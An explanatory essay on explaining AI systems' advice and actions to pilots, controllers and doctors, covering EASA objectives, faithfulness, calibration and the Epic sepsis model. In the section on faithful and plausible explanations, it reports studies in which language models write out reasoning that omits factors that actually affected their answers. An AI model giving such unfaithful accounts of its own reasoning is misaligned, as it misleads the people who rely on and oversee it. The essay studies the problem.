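# Explaining the actions and advice of AI systems in safety-critical work: what an explanation must contain and how to test whether people understand it

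## What an explanation is, and what it is to understand one

An explanation of an AI system is information that tells a person why the system produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Work on such explanations goes back to the medical expert systems of the 1970s, and the field is now called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Machine learning made the problem harder because engineers can read the rules in a conventional program, but even a neural network's developers can learn little by inspecting the many numbers that make it up, which nobody wrote by hand. Pilots, air traffic controllers, doctors and plant operators, whose mistakes can kill, now work with systems that contain such models.

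Aviation regulators call a system *AI-based* if at least one part of it, usually a trained model, uses AI methods. The *users* of such a system are the operators or domain experts who act on its advice or supervise its actions.

### Advice and action

Some of these systems only advise. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration launched an AI system that helps controllers with flight routes. Controllers keep the final decision, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026), so the system's advice affects an aircraft only if a controller acts on it.

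Other systems act while a person watches. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet on a flight from Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft's Autoland system engaged by itself, selected an airport and flew there, although neither pilot was incapacitated. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that after initial confusion the pilots chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it, and that the aircraft landed safely. Autoland is conventional automation, but a pilot who supervises an AI-based system is in the same position.

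The controller needs grounds for choosing a route, whereas the two pilots had to decide whether to let an action already under way continue. To decide that, it helps to know where the aircraft is heading, why it is going there, and what it will do next. The timing also differs, because an explanation of an action may reach the user when the action is half over, and doing nothing then amounts to consent.

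The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its classification of AI on this difference. Under its March 2024 concept paper, the user of a Level 1 system makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system may select and carry out actions by itself, while the user oversees it, can override it at any time and remains accountable. A Level 3 system has full authority, and the person monitors it remotely or has no part in the operation. EASA (2026) proposed guidance for Level 3 only in June 2026. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) conceded that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked for a workable role with training, alerts, and means of override and recovery.

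### An invented diversion

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. An airliner must divert because its destination has closed. Airport A is 18 minutes away and airport B is 27. The flight-deck adviser, an AI system that recommends diversion airports, recommends B. Its explanation is that the forecast crosswind at A (the part of the wind blowing across the runway) is 34 knots, above the airline's limit of 30.

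The crew decides here, so the invented adviser belongs at Level 1. If it also turned the aircraft toward B but the crew could override it, it would belong at Level 2, and the same sentence about the wind would serve a different purpose.

### What counts as an explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and merges them. By the merged definition, an explanation is a piece of information that helps someone understand some matter, in a given context and for a given goal, where that person represents a group with similar background knowledge. In the invented diversion, the information is the pair of wind figures and the matter is the choice of B over A. The context is a flight with a closed destination and a finite amount of fuel, and the goal is a sound decision about where to land. The group is airline pilots, and the same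 two figures may explain nothing to the passengers.

"Contributes" is deliberately weaker than the wording of one earlier definition, which required the information to *make* the person understand. A single message rarely does that. Even the weaker wording builds some success into the definition, so a message that left every pilot baffled would not count as an explanation. That is inconvenient for anyone who wants to test explanations. It seems cleaner to count any information users receive about the system's reasons or general behavior as an explanation, and then to ask how good it is. EASA's terms allow this. It uses *explanation* for the information itself and *explainability* for the capability to provide information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

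Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, argue that an explanation has to bring two parties into line on which features of a situation they attend to and which ones matter. They object to treating it as something a machine delivers to a person, as definitions of this kind can suggest. In a road-traffic task that they discuss, participants chose how to control traffic at a highway ramp and compared their answer with a computer's. A common error was to overlook that the two answers concerned different ramps. The person should not automatically defer to the machine's view, either. The captain in the invented diversion could accept the figure of 34 knots and still hold that a sick passenger and a hospital near A outweigh it. Writing for the research center CREST, Baber puts the user's question as "why are you telling me that?", which is at least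 as much about consequences as about algorithms.

### One output or general behavior, and for whom

"B, because of the crosswind at A" explains one output. "The adviser rejects any airport whose forecast crosswind exceeds the limit, and it ignores hospitals" explains how the invented system behaves in general. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, uses the usual names for these, *local* and *global* explanation. A crew can learn the global explanation in a classroom months before the flight. The captain with the sick passenger needs it, because the explanation about the crosswind doesn't reveal that the adviser ignores hospitals.

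Many local explanations may not add up to a global one. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), the two may produce different types of understanding, through different mental processes. A local explanation helps someone understand why the model made one prediction, while a simplified stand-in for the whole model helps them understand the model itself. If these are different types of understanding, a good test result for one is little evidence of the other.

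What people want from an explanation also depends on their role. EASA observes that developers, certifiers and accident investigators all want details of the system's inner workings, such as which inputs cause which outputs and where the model performs poorly. Crews and controllers want to anticipate what the system will do and make sense of what it has done, in no more detail than the operation allows. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, make similar distinctions for an AI system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to know why the system produced one output. The hiring manager, who has to answer for the decision, may need to know how the system uses information about applicants in general, and a developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code produces the ranking. In medicine,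 the patient is roughly in the applicant's position, subject to a decision but never operating the system, and the doctor is in the manager's.

### What it is to understand

To "understand" something can mean several things. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) separates comprehension, which is knowing *that* something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing *how* to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. In one of the paper's examples, a short program prints the song about 99 bottles. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, while someone with deep comprehension may notice that one line will come out as "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the faulty line takes deep enabledness. Similarly, a pilot with shallow comprehension of the invented adviser knows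 that it avoids strong crosswinds, while a pilot with deeper comprehension realizes that it works from a forecast and asks how old the forecast is.

Speith and colleagues propose defining understanding by abilities that other people can observe, in six clusters: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. One reason to define it this way is that people judge their own understanding poorly. The article cites a 2002 study by Rozenblit and Keil, who had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found them systematically overconfident about their understanding of them. A user's report that an explanation was clear is therefore weak evidence that the user understood it. *Comprehension*, in the observable sense that matters for safety, is what a user can correctly infer, predict or detect about the system after receiving the explanation. This definition is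 slightly wider than Buschmeier and colleagues' because predicting and detecting partly require know-how.

### Faithful, plausible, understood, useful

Praise for an explanation as "good" can mean any of four things.

- It is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what really determined the output. Suppose that the invented adviser had in fact favored B because most of the airline's past diversions went there. The forecast would still be 34 knots and the limit still 30, so every word about the weather would be true, and the explanation would be false about the adviser.
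- It is *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that this holds whether or not the system was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Researchers often score plausibility by how closely an explanation resembles one that a human gave, which rewards the system for sounding like a person.
- Users have *understood* it if they now have comprehension of the system. A pilot who has understood the invented adviser can work out what it would probably recommend if the forecast at A fell to 25 knots.
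- It *improves decisions* if users accept good advice and reject bad advice more often with it than without it. Researchers call that pattern appropriate reliance. A crew that has just heard from the tower at A that the crosswind is down to 20 knots could use the adviser's explanation to see that its forecast is out of date.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) repeats an earlier review's similar warning that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related outcomes but not interchangeable. In actual cases, they can diverge widely.

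A true account can sound wrong. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, discuss the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. They list reasons that such a car might give afterward: it did not recognize a person pushing a bicycle, say, or it assigned itself the right of way. Either would satisfy most listeners. The preliminary findings of the investigation, which they relegate to a footnote, were stranger. The system had detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was disabled, to prevent erratic driving. A car that had worked out that it must brake, and could not, is harder to credit than one that failed to see. (That is a judgment about listeners, not a measurement.)

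An explanation that is plausible but gives no understanding is the more dangerous case. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a system in which a second model, trained on reasons written by people, writes the reasons for the first model's outputs. The text tends to read well, but nothing guarantees that it matches what the first model did. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge is both persuaded and misinformed, which they suggest may be the worst case. Language models raise the same difficulty when they write out their own reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which the written steps formed a valid path to the answer but omitted factors that had affected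 it. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use indirect tests with different assumptions, and that the results can vary with the task and the model.

People can also understand a system without making better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw a black box. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what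 the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than the other groups did, even though its estimates were better than their own. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the formula were less likely to correct that error than those who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, and a later experiment supports this: when a note pointed out the odd layouts, the difference nearly disappeared. The participants were laypeople recruited online, and guessing a price is very different from deciding on a diversion. But unfaithfulness cannot explain the result, because the explanation was the model's own formula.

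*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations written by a language model made participants rely more on AI predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

One exception is the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent. The effect is small, and its confidence interval (odds ratios from 1.00 to 1.33) includes no effect. Even if the effect is real, a better decision does not prove that the person understood the system. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that a summary of a model's accuracy, identical in every case, can be more useful than a signal with more information about the particular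 case, if the summary leads people to make better use of their own knowledge. For example, a notice that the invented adviser is often wrong in winter would not explain why it chose B, but it might lead the crew to check the weather.

Each of the four properties therefore needs its own evidence, and there is a sensible order for gathering it. Developers first show that the system is safe, since a clear explanation of bad advice only makes the advice easier to follow. They then specify what each group of people must learn and when, produce the explanation, and check it against the system. They test it with users after that check, because testing an unfaithful explanation would measure how well people had learned something false. Acceptance comes last, when a regulator, airline or hospital judges whether the results are good enough for the system to go into service.

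## Showing that the system is safe before explaining it

Explaining a system's advice presupposes that the advice is usually worth having. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA calls *learning assurance* a prerequisite for confidence in a system that uses machine learning, and says that explainability is "impractical" without that confidence. Learning assurance is the planned evidence that a trained model performs its intended function within its *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which tests have shown the system to perform as specified.

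The paper doesn't give a long argument for the condition, though one is easy to make. But several medical researchers want explanations to come earlier, as part of the evidence that a system is safe.

### Learning assurance

Engineers of conventional aircraft software write down what the software must do and check the design against those requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that this method works poorly for a trained model, because the model's behavior comes from data rather than from instructions. The white paper, by specialists from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railways, describes three ways a model can fail to match the function it is meant to learn. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the function closely, the training examples are only a sample of the situations the model will meet,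 and the training procedure may not find the best available solution. A reviewer who read the code line by line might find nothing wrong in any of these cases.

Learning assurance therefore concentrates on the data, the training and the tests. EASA wants developers to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the model reaches a specified level of performance and maintains it on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. For the most critical functions, some of the methods for showing this do not exist yet, so EASA proposed to initially accept no machine learning at the two most demanding assurance levels for airborne equipment.

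This evidence does not prove that a system is free of error. It is usually presented in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) argue that the conclusion of a safety case is always fallible. They discuss an AI system that predicts whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The number of patients it wrongly calls ready is a matter of fact, but whoever set the requirements made a value judgment about how many such errors to tolerate.

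### Why explanations cannot make up for a poor system

An explanation gives the user reasons to accept an output, whether or not the output is right. Neither persuasive explanations from a language model nor the visible formula for apartment prices improved people's decisions. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, without measuring the effect, that explanations constructed after the fact for a black-box model give users a false impression that they understand the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

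Explaining a wrong output can help people catch the error. The crew in the invented example could spot the outdated forecast because they had the tower's wind report. The argument therefore depends on how many errors explanations expose.

Suppose the invented adviser is wrong in 2 percent of diversions, and its explanations let crews catch 60 percent of those errors. Crews miss the other 40 percent, so 0.8 percent of diversions (0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008), or one in 125, still go wrong. If the airline will tolerate only one in 100,000, crews can miss only 0.05 percent of the errors (0.00001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.0005) and must catch the other 99.95 percent. Crews under time pressure would be very unlikely to manage that.

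Most of the improvement has to come from the adviser itself. By the same calculation, if crews still catch 60 percent of its errors, it can be wrong in at most one diversion in 40,000, which is 800 times better than one in 50. The explanations reduce uncaught errors by a factor of only 2.5.

Even this calculation overstates the benefit of the explanations, because it assumes that crews never reject good advice. If they rejected only 1 percent of the correct recommendations, that would affect 0.98 percent of diversions, more than the share in which an error gets through, although many of those flights would still end at a good airport. The calculation also treats the 60 percent rate as fixed, when it surely depends on the error. A crew that had the same outdated forecast as the adviser and had heard nothing from the tower would find the explanation convincing.

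People who rely on explanations to keep patients safe tend to assume that doctors have the technical and quantitative expertise to examine a model and even debug it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), which concerns a tool for predicting sepsis, points out that this assumption needs examining. Doctors know a great deal about patients, but examining and debugging a model takes different skills.

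### What has to be in place first

EASA's paper has numbered objectives for most of what a developer needs before explaining anything to a crew. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the invented adviser.

| What must be in place | EASA objective | The invented adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Performance evidence | Learning assurance objectives | Results on past diversions that played no part in training |
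| A defined operating domain | CO-04 | Forecasts less than two hours old; runways over 2,000 meters; a lower wind limit if the runway is wet |
| Monitoring of inputs and outputs | EXP-05, EXP-06 | Checks that the forecast is fresh and that the recommended airport is within fuel range |
| A level of confidence in each output, and a check that it is high enough | EXP-04, EXP-07 | A percentage for each recommendation, with a flag below 90 percent |
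| A procedure for when a monitor trips | EXP-18, EXP-19 | A warning in time to act, and training to set the recommendation aside and choose an airport without it |

Monitoring has to cover the distribution of inputs as well as their range. For example, every flight in a new winter schedule might fall within the adviser's permitted limits, even though the schedule contains far more snowbound northern airports than the training data did. Checking each flight separately would miss this shift, so the monitoring also has to compare many flights with the training data.

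A level of confidence is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. If the adviser makes 200 recommendations with 90 percent confidence, about 180 of them should prove sound. If only 140 do, the true figure is 70 percent, and a crew that relies on the stated figure will trust the adviser too much.

Even well-calibrated confidence figures may not help crews decide which recommendations to doubt. An adviser that is wrong 2 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 98 percent to every recommendation. Suppose instead that out of 1,000 recommendations it attaches 99.9 percent to 900 and 81 percent to the other 100, and that both figures are accurate. It still makes about 20 errors, but 19 of them are among the 100 doubtful cases. If crews set those 100 aside, about one error remains in the 900 they accept. In this invented case,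 crews avoid 95 percent of the errors by using a number and a rule, without any explanation, but they get no advice in one diversion out of ten.

The procedure for using a monitor's output matters as much as the monitor, because a crew that sees "81 percent" and has no rule for it has to go back to weighing the adviser's reasons. EASA wants training and instructions to cover what users should do with these outputs. Monitors of this kind don't help with errors that the system makes inside its operating domain and with high confidence, which only better performance can reduce.

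### Sepsis alerts in use before the evidence

Hundreds of hospitals in the United States adopted an AI system that predicts sepsis before outsiders had established how well it worked. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and doctors need to recognize it early. Epic Systems, a large vendor of medical records software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes.

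Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. They used a standard measure, the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 50 percent. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic claimed 76 to 83 percent and the researchers found 63. The model issued alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that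 Epic disputed the study.

Much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong given its definitions. But a model trained on such data learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it, and clinicians most need help with the cases they miss.

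Opacity was not the main trouble. The model was a form of logistic regression, a type that Delseny and colleagues list among the easily interpretable ones, although Epic kept it proprietary. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suspect that its use of antibiotics as an input contributed to the poor results. Imagine an alert which explained that the patient's antibiotics had raised the score. A doctor at the bedside would probably find that sensible, since antibiotics go with infection. A developer should find it alarming, because it means that the score partly echoes a decision that a doctor has already made. (The Michigan study measured the accuracy of the scores and did not test explanations, so this is conjecture.)

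Later tests of the same model gave areas under the curve ranging from 47 percent, which is worse than chance, to 83 percent, according to figures cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

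Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found areas under the curve of 82 to 92 percent, better than the old version at every site. But when the alert threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what a score of 30 meant.

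The new version also has a limited operating domain. It is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan this left about 30 percent of sepsis cases without a usable prediction before onset. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

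### Explanations as evidence of safety

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, until suitable explanation methods exist, rigorous testing, including tests on outside data, is a more direct way to achieve what people hope to get from explanations. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

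Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this is a "false dichotomy". They agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but point out that trials are slow and expensive and often fail. If an explanation method shows that a model relies on something clinically implausible, the developer can discard the model before any patient takes part in a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. They note that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. In their view, whether a tool needs explanations depends on what it is used for. A tool that speeds up image reconstruction may not need them, while one that predicts complications might.

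Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) treat explanations as part of the safety case in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. An assessor can compare a conventional device's behavior with its specification, but a trained model often has no clear specification, so explanations of what it has learned provide some of the missing evidence. They conclude that this evidence is valuable but not sufficient by itself.

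A robot can supply evidence of this kind on request. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design for a rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste. An inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain point. The software tries out the instruction without moving the rover, finds that the plan fails, and reports that the point is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. The explanation therefore also tests the safety rule. This works because the rover's main decisions follow explicit rules, while machine learning handles narrower jobs such as vision. The test would not reveal an error in the rover's map. The design had not yet been built. Such checks need to be planned for, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends writing testability into the requirements.

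Explanations can mislead developers too. *Position: XAI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) cites results in which popular explanation methods systematically attributed importance to inputs unrelated to what the model was meant to predict. This limits their use for validating a model, though they are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an explanation points to a fault, the developer can test whether it is real, and a false alarm takes some time to rule out. An explanation that points to no fault is weak evidence that none exists.

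Most of the disagreement is about explanations for different audiences at different stages. EASA says in one passage both that learning assurance is a prerequisite for explainability and that explainability methods will support learning assurance. The two claims avoid circularity if they refer to different explanations. Engineers and certifiers use explanations during development to look for bias and unintended behavior, while crews receive them in service, when those problems should already have been found. The prerequisite makes most sense for the explanations that crews receive.

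One conflict remains, because Cinà and colleagues also want users to watch for failures that validation missed, which gives clinicians and pilots some of the engineering work. How much they can contribute depends on how reliable the system already is. If an adviser were wrong in 2 percent of diversions, an airline with 1,000 diversions a year would see 20 errors annually, and its crews' reports would soon expose the problem. If the adviser were wrong once in 40,000 diversions, the airline would see one error in 40 years. Users' reports are therefore most informative about systems that should never have entered service. They could still help if conditions changed and an approved system drifted out of its operating domain, but EASA also expects developers to look for such drift in recorded data, which does not depend on a pilot noticing it.

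## Specifying who is told what, and when

Once a system is good enough to be worth explaining, its developers have to decide which facts to give each user. In objective EXP-10, EASA asks them to determine how much explanation is needed for each output that matters to a user's task. The invented diversion adviser, for example, needs to give reasons for its recommendation, but its warning that a forecast is too old mainly needs an instruction on what the crew should do next.

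### Starting from what could go wrong

A specification can begin with the mistakes a user could make and the decision that depends on the output. Suppose the diverting airliner has fuel for 80 minutes and must land with 30 minutes' worth left. Airport B is 27 minutes away, so the fuel would let the crew wait 23 minutes before turning towards it (80 − 30 − 27). But thunderstorms will reach A in 40 minutes and B in 45, so the crew can wait only 18 minutes if they are to reach B before the storm does (45 − 27).

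Telling the crew the age of the forecast would help prevent them from relying on an old one and flying to B when the wind at A has already dropped, which would delay a sick passenger by nine minutes. Telling them the crosswind at A and its limit would help prevent them from distrusting the adviser and attempting a landing there when the wind is above the limit. Telling them when the storms will reach B would help prevent them from checking their fuel, spending 20 minutes weighing the options, and arriving two minutes after the storms.

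This suggests asking, for each proposed item, what error a user could make without it. If nobody can name one, the item probably belongs in a manual.

The specification also needs to state how long the user has before the decision is due, here 18 minutes, and how long the user can look at the screen. The second figure may be a few seconds, since the pilots are also flying the aircraft, talking to controllers and working through checklists. They won't read several pages of explanation, even though 18 minutes would be long enough to do so.

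### Finding out what users need

Developers rarely know the work well enough to list these errors alone. Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, propose studying the work in the field. Researchers watch people at work, interview them, and have them think aloud while performing a task. They record the rules, the working conditions and the strategies that experts use. Designers use these findings to decide what to explain, why, in what form and when. Cabour and colleagues illustrate the method with a case in aircraft maintenance.

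In their scheme, developers choose the type of model partly according to what users need. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, instead tailor explanations to operators at the end, after the system has produced them. Considering users' needs earlier seems better for safety. If crews turn out to need the age of every forecast, but the adviser discards it on input, redesigning the display cannot recover it.

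Scenario-based interviews are a cheaper way to find out what information people want. Luckcuck and colleagues describe earlier research in which researchers presented scenarios to 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend sampling every group whose trust depends on the explanations, including regulators. They also mention a technique that uses short stories to raise ethical requirements indirectly, because people asked directly tend to give the answer that sounds best.

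Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict (aircraft on course to come too close) and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then went through 11 goals a controller might have at that moment, such as making sure the solution was safe or resolving a disagreement with the system. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would need an explanation and, if so, what kind.

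All eight participants needed an explanation for writing a report, and seven considered it essential for justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six reported a strong need for one when they wanted to learn from the system or see why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Most of these explanations can wait until the traffic has passed, and a good log would provide much of what is needed without adding text to the radar screen.

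Controllers were less likely to want an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment. That is a sensible way to save effort, but a controller and the system can also agree because they share a mistake, such as relying on the same outdated forecast, and then nobody will ask for the reasons. The interviews recorded what eight users expected to want from an imaginary system, so an analysis of errors is also needed to identify information that users would not think to ask for.

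Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah's Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI offers a way to check the resulting list for gaps. A user has *situation awareness* when they perceive the current situation, understand what it means and can project what comes next. The framework applies these three levels to the AI system itself. The crew should perceive that the adviser has recommended B, understand that the crosswind ruled out A, and be able to project that a weaker crosswind would make A an option again. A message can easily cover the first two levels and neglect the third. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) reports an experiment that used the levels to compare explanation techniques, asking participants a set of questions for each level.

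### From clear wording to valid content

EASA's objectives EXP-11 to EXP-17 describe what a developer should then specify. Under EXP-11, an explanation should be presented in a clear and unambiguous form. "Wind at A 34" would fail because 34 could be the total wind or only the crosswind, and the limit of 30 applies only to the crosswind.

EXP-12 calls for relevant explanations, meaning ones that the recipient can use to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. "The model ranked B highest" is true and clear, but it doesn't help a pilot make that assessment. "Crosswind 34, limit 30" is relevant because the pilot can compare the two numbers and check the first with the tower.

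EXP-13 covers the level of detail, which should depend on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and anyone in a hurry needs less. Luckcuck and colleagues likewise suggest giving less detail in an emergency, to save time that could be used to avert the danger, and caution that too much information can delay an operator's decisions even in normal operation.

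Trust is harder to defend as a basis for deciding how much detail to give. EASA reasons that users who trust a system might accept less detail, while those who don't might ask for more. That may well describe what people want, but a system designed this way would give the least information to crews that trust it too much, who are the most likely to miss an error. It would be safer to set a minimum level of detail according to the hazards and let trust affect only what is added to it. EASA itself notes that an explanation can properly lower trust, for example by warning of a malfunction.

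The same minimum should apply under EXP-14, which lets users adjust the level of detail where the system offers that option. A pilot, for example, shouldn't be able to turn off the display of the forecast's age, even if they find it tedious. The designer can set a default level, the user can change it in advance, or the system can adapt it to the circumstances within limits the designer has set.

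EXP-15 covers when to explain, and EXP-16 adds that users should be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. EASA treats training as the earliest time to explain. It calls what users learn there *latent explainability*, because they can later use it to work out why the system did something. During an operation, users should be told about an action beforehand if it affects how the operation continues. For example, EASA says the crew has to know before a system lowers the landing gear, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling people. The more immediate an action's effect, the more reason there is to announce it first, but information with a long-term effect on the operation can be given during the action.

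Some explanations should wait, and EASA sees no benefit in giving one in real time when the situation is time-critical. But the system can't withhold everything, since a crew may need a particular fact because time is short. EASA's position makes sense if the system can give its reasons later but must tell the crew immediately what action it plans and any limit on that action's safety.

Under EXP-17, the developer should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA states this objective in a single sentence and suggests no method for showing compliance, even though an invalid explanation could meet all the other objectives. The specification can at least define what validity would mean. For the invented adviser, it would mean that the recommendation should change if the crosswind at A were lowered below the limit and everything else stayed the same.

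### How much detail fits into ten seconds

Venditti and colleagues worked out how to balance detail against time for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. Their prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, suggests the order in which aircraft should use the airport's single runway. They began with a military model that arranges information in six layers, from a summary that takes about 10 seconds to absorb to complete data that takes more than an hour. After a task analysis and a first session with controllers, they cut the layers to four and shortened the times.

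- An overview of expected traffic, to absorb in under 5 seconds.
- A change in the sequence and the main reason for it, in under 10 seconds.
- The data that led to the change, in under a minute, when the controller clicks on an aircraft.
- A log of all the changes, in one to five minutes, for the debriefing after the shift.

Each layer contains the one before it, so a controller who asks for more doesn't have to start again. These times are the designers' targets. The early sessions used simple mock-ups, which cannot show whether a controller with ten aircraft waiting would meet those targets.

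The second layer's brevity also limits how much it can explain. After considering several versions, the team settled on the phrase "Expected time to use the runway", followed by a time. The program that calculates the sequence also calculates this time, so it makes the order of the aircraft easier to follow but does little to explain why the program put them in that order. If an arriving aircraft has slowed unexpectedly and lost its place, the controller may have to open the third layer to find out. Under EXP-12, the phrase is sufficient only if a controller can use the time to judge whether the sequence makes sense, which an experienced controller with a view of the traffic may be able to do.

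### How the need changes with the system's authority

EASA divides its levels of authority into 1A to 3B and expects the purpose of explanations to change from one to the next.

| Level | EASA's example | What the user needs an explanation for |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that makes other air traffic easier to see | Nothing beyond the existing rules for displays |
| 1B | An assistant that offers the best diversion or route | Making a decision |
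| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach | Cooperating under a fixed division of tasks, with feedback on what the system has decided or done |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Negotiating and arguing toward a common goal |
| 3A | One person on the ground managing several drones | Deciding whether to override the system |
| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing during operation, because there is no user |

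The invented adviser is a clear case of 1B. If it could also turn the aircraft, the message would have to arrive before the turn and include instructions for stopping it. At 2B, the captain might reply that a passenger needs a hospital, and the system would have to take that into account or explain why it couldn't.

Giving an AI system more authority doesn't always increase the need for explanation. A person who manages several drones at Level 3A doesn't watch any of them continuously, so an alert may concern an aircraft they haven't looked at for half an hour. The explanation has to start with where that aircraft is and what it is doing. At Level 3B, nobody needs an explanation during the flight, but investigators will still want to know what happened, and EXP-09 requires developers to provide recorded data for them.

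EASA's exemption for Level 1A is reasonable when it covers explaining the reasons behind an output, but less so when it covers explaining the system's limits. A pilot doesn't need to know why the display has highlighted an aircraft, but it would help to know if the display often misses gliders.

The third issue of EASA's concept paper, proposed in June 2026, covers Level 3 as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit statements. EASA's conference paper describes a new Level 0, below the others, for automation that gathers and analyzes information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the issue's opening chapters, reports two new forms of oversight for Level 3: remote oversight, in which a person steps in only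 when the system alerts them, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system monitors the system in place of a person.

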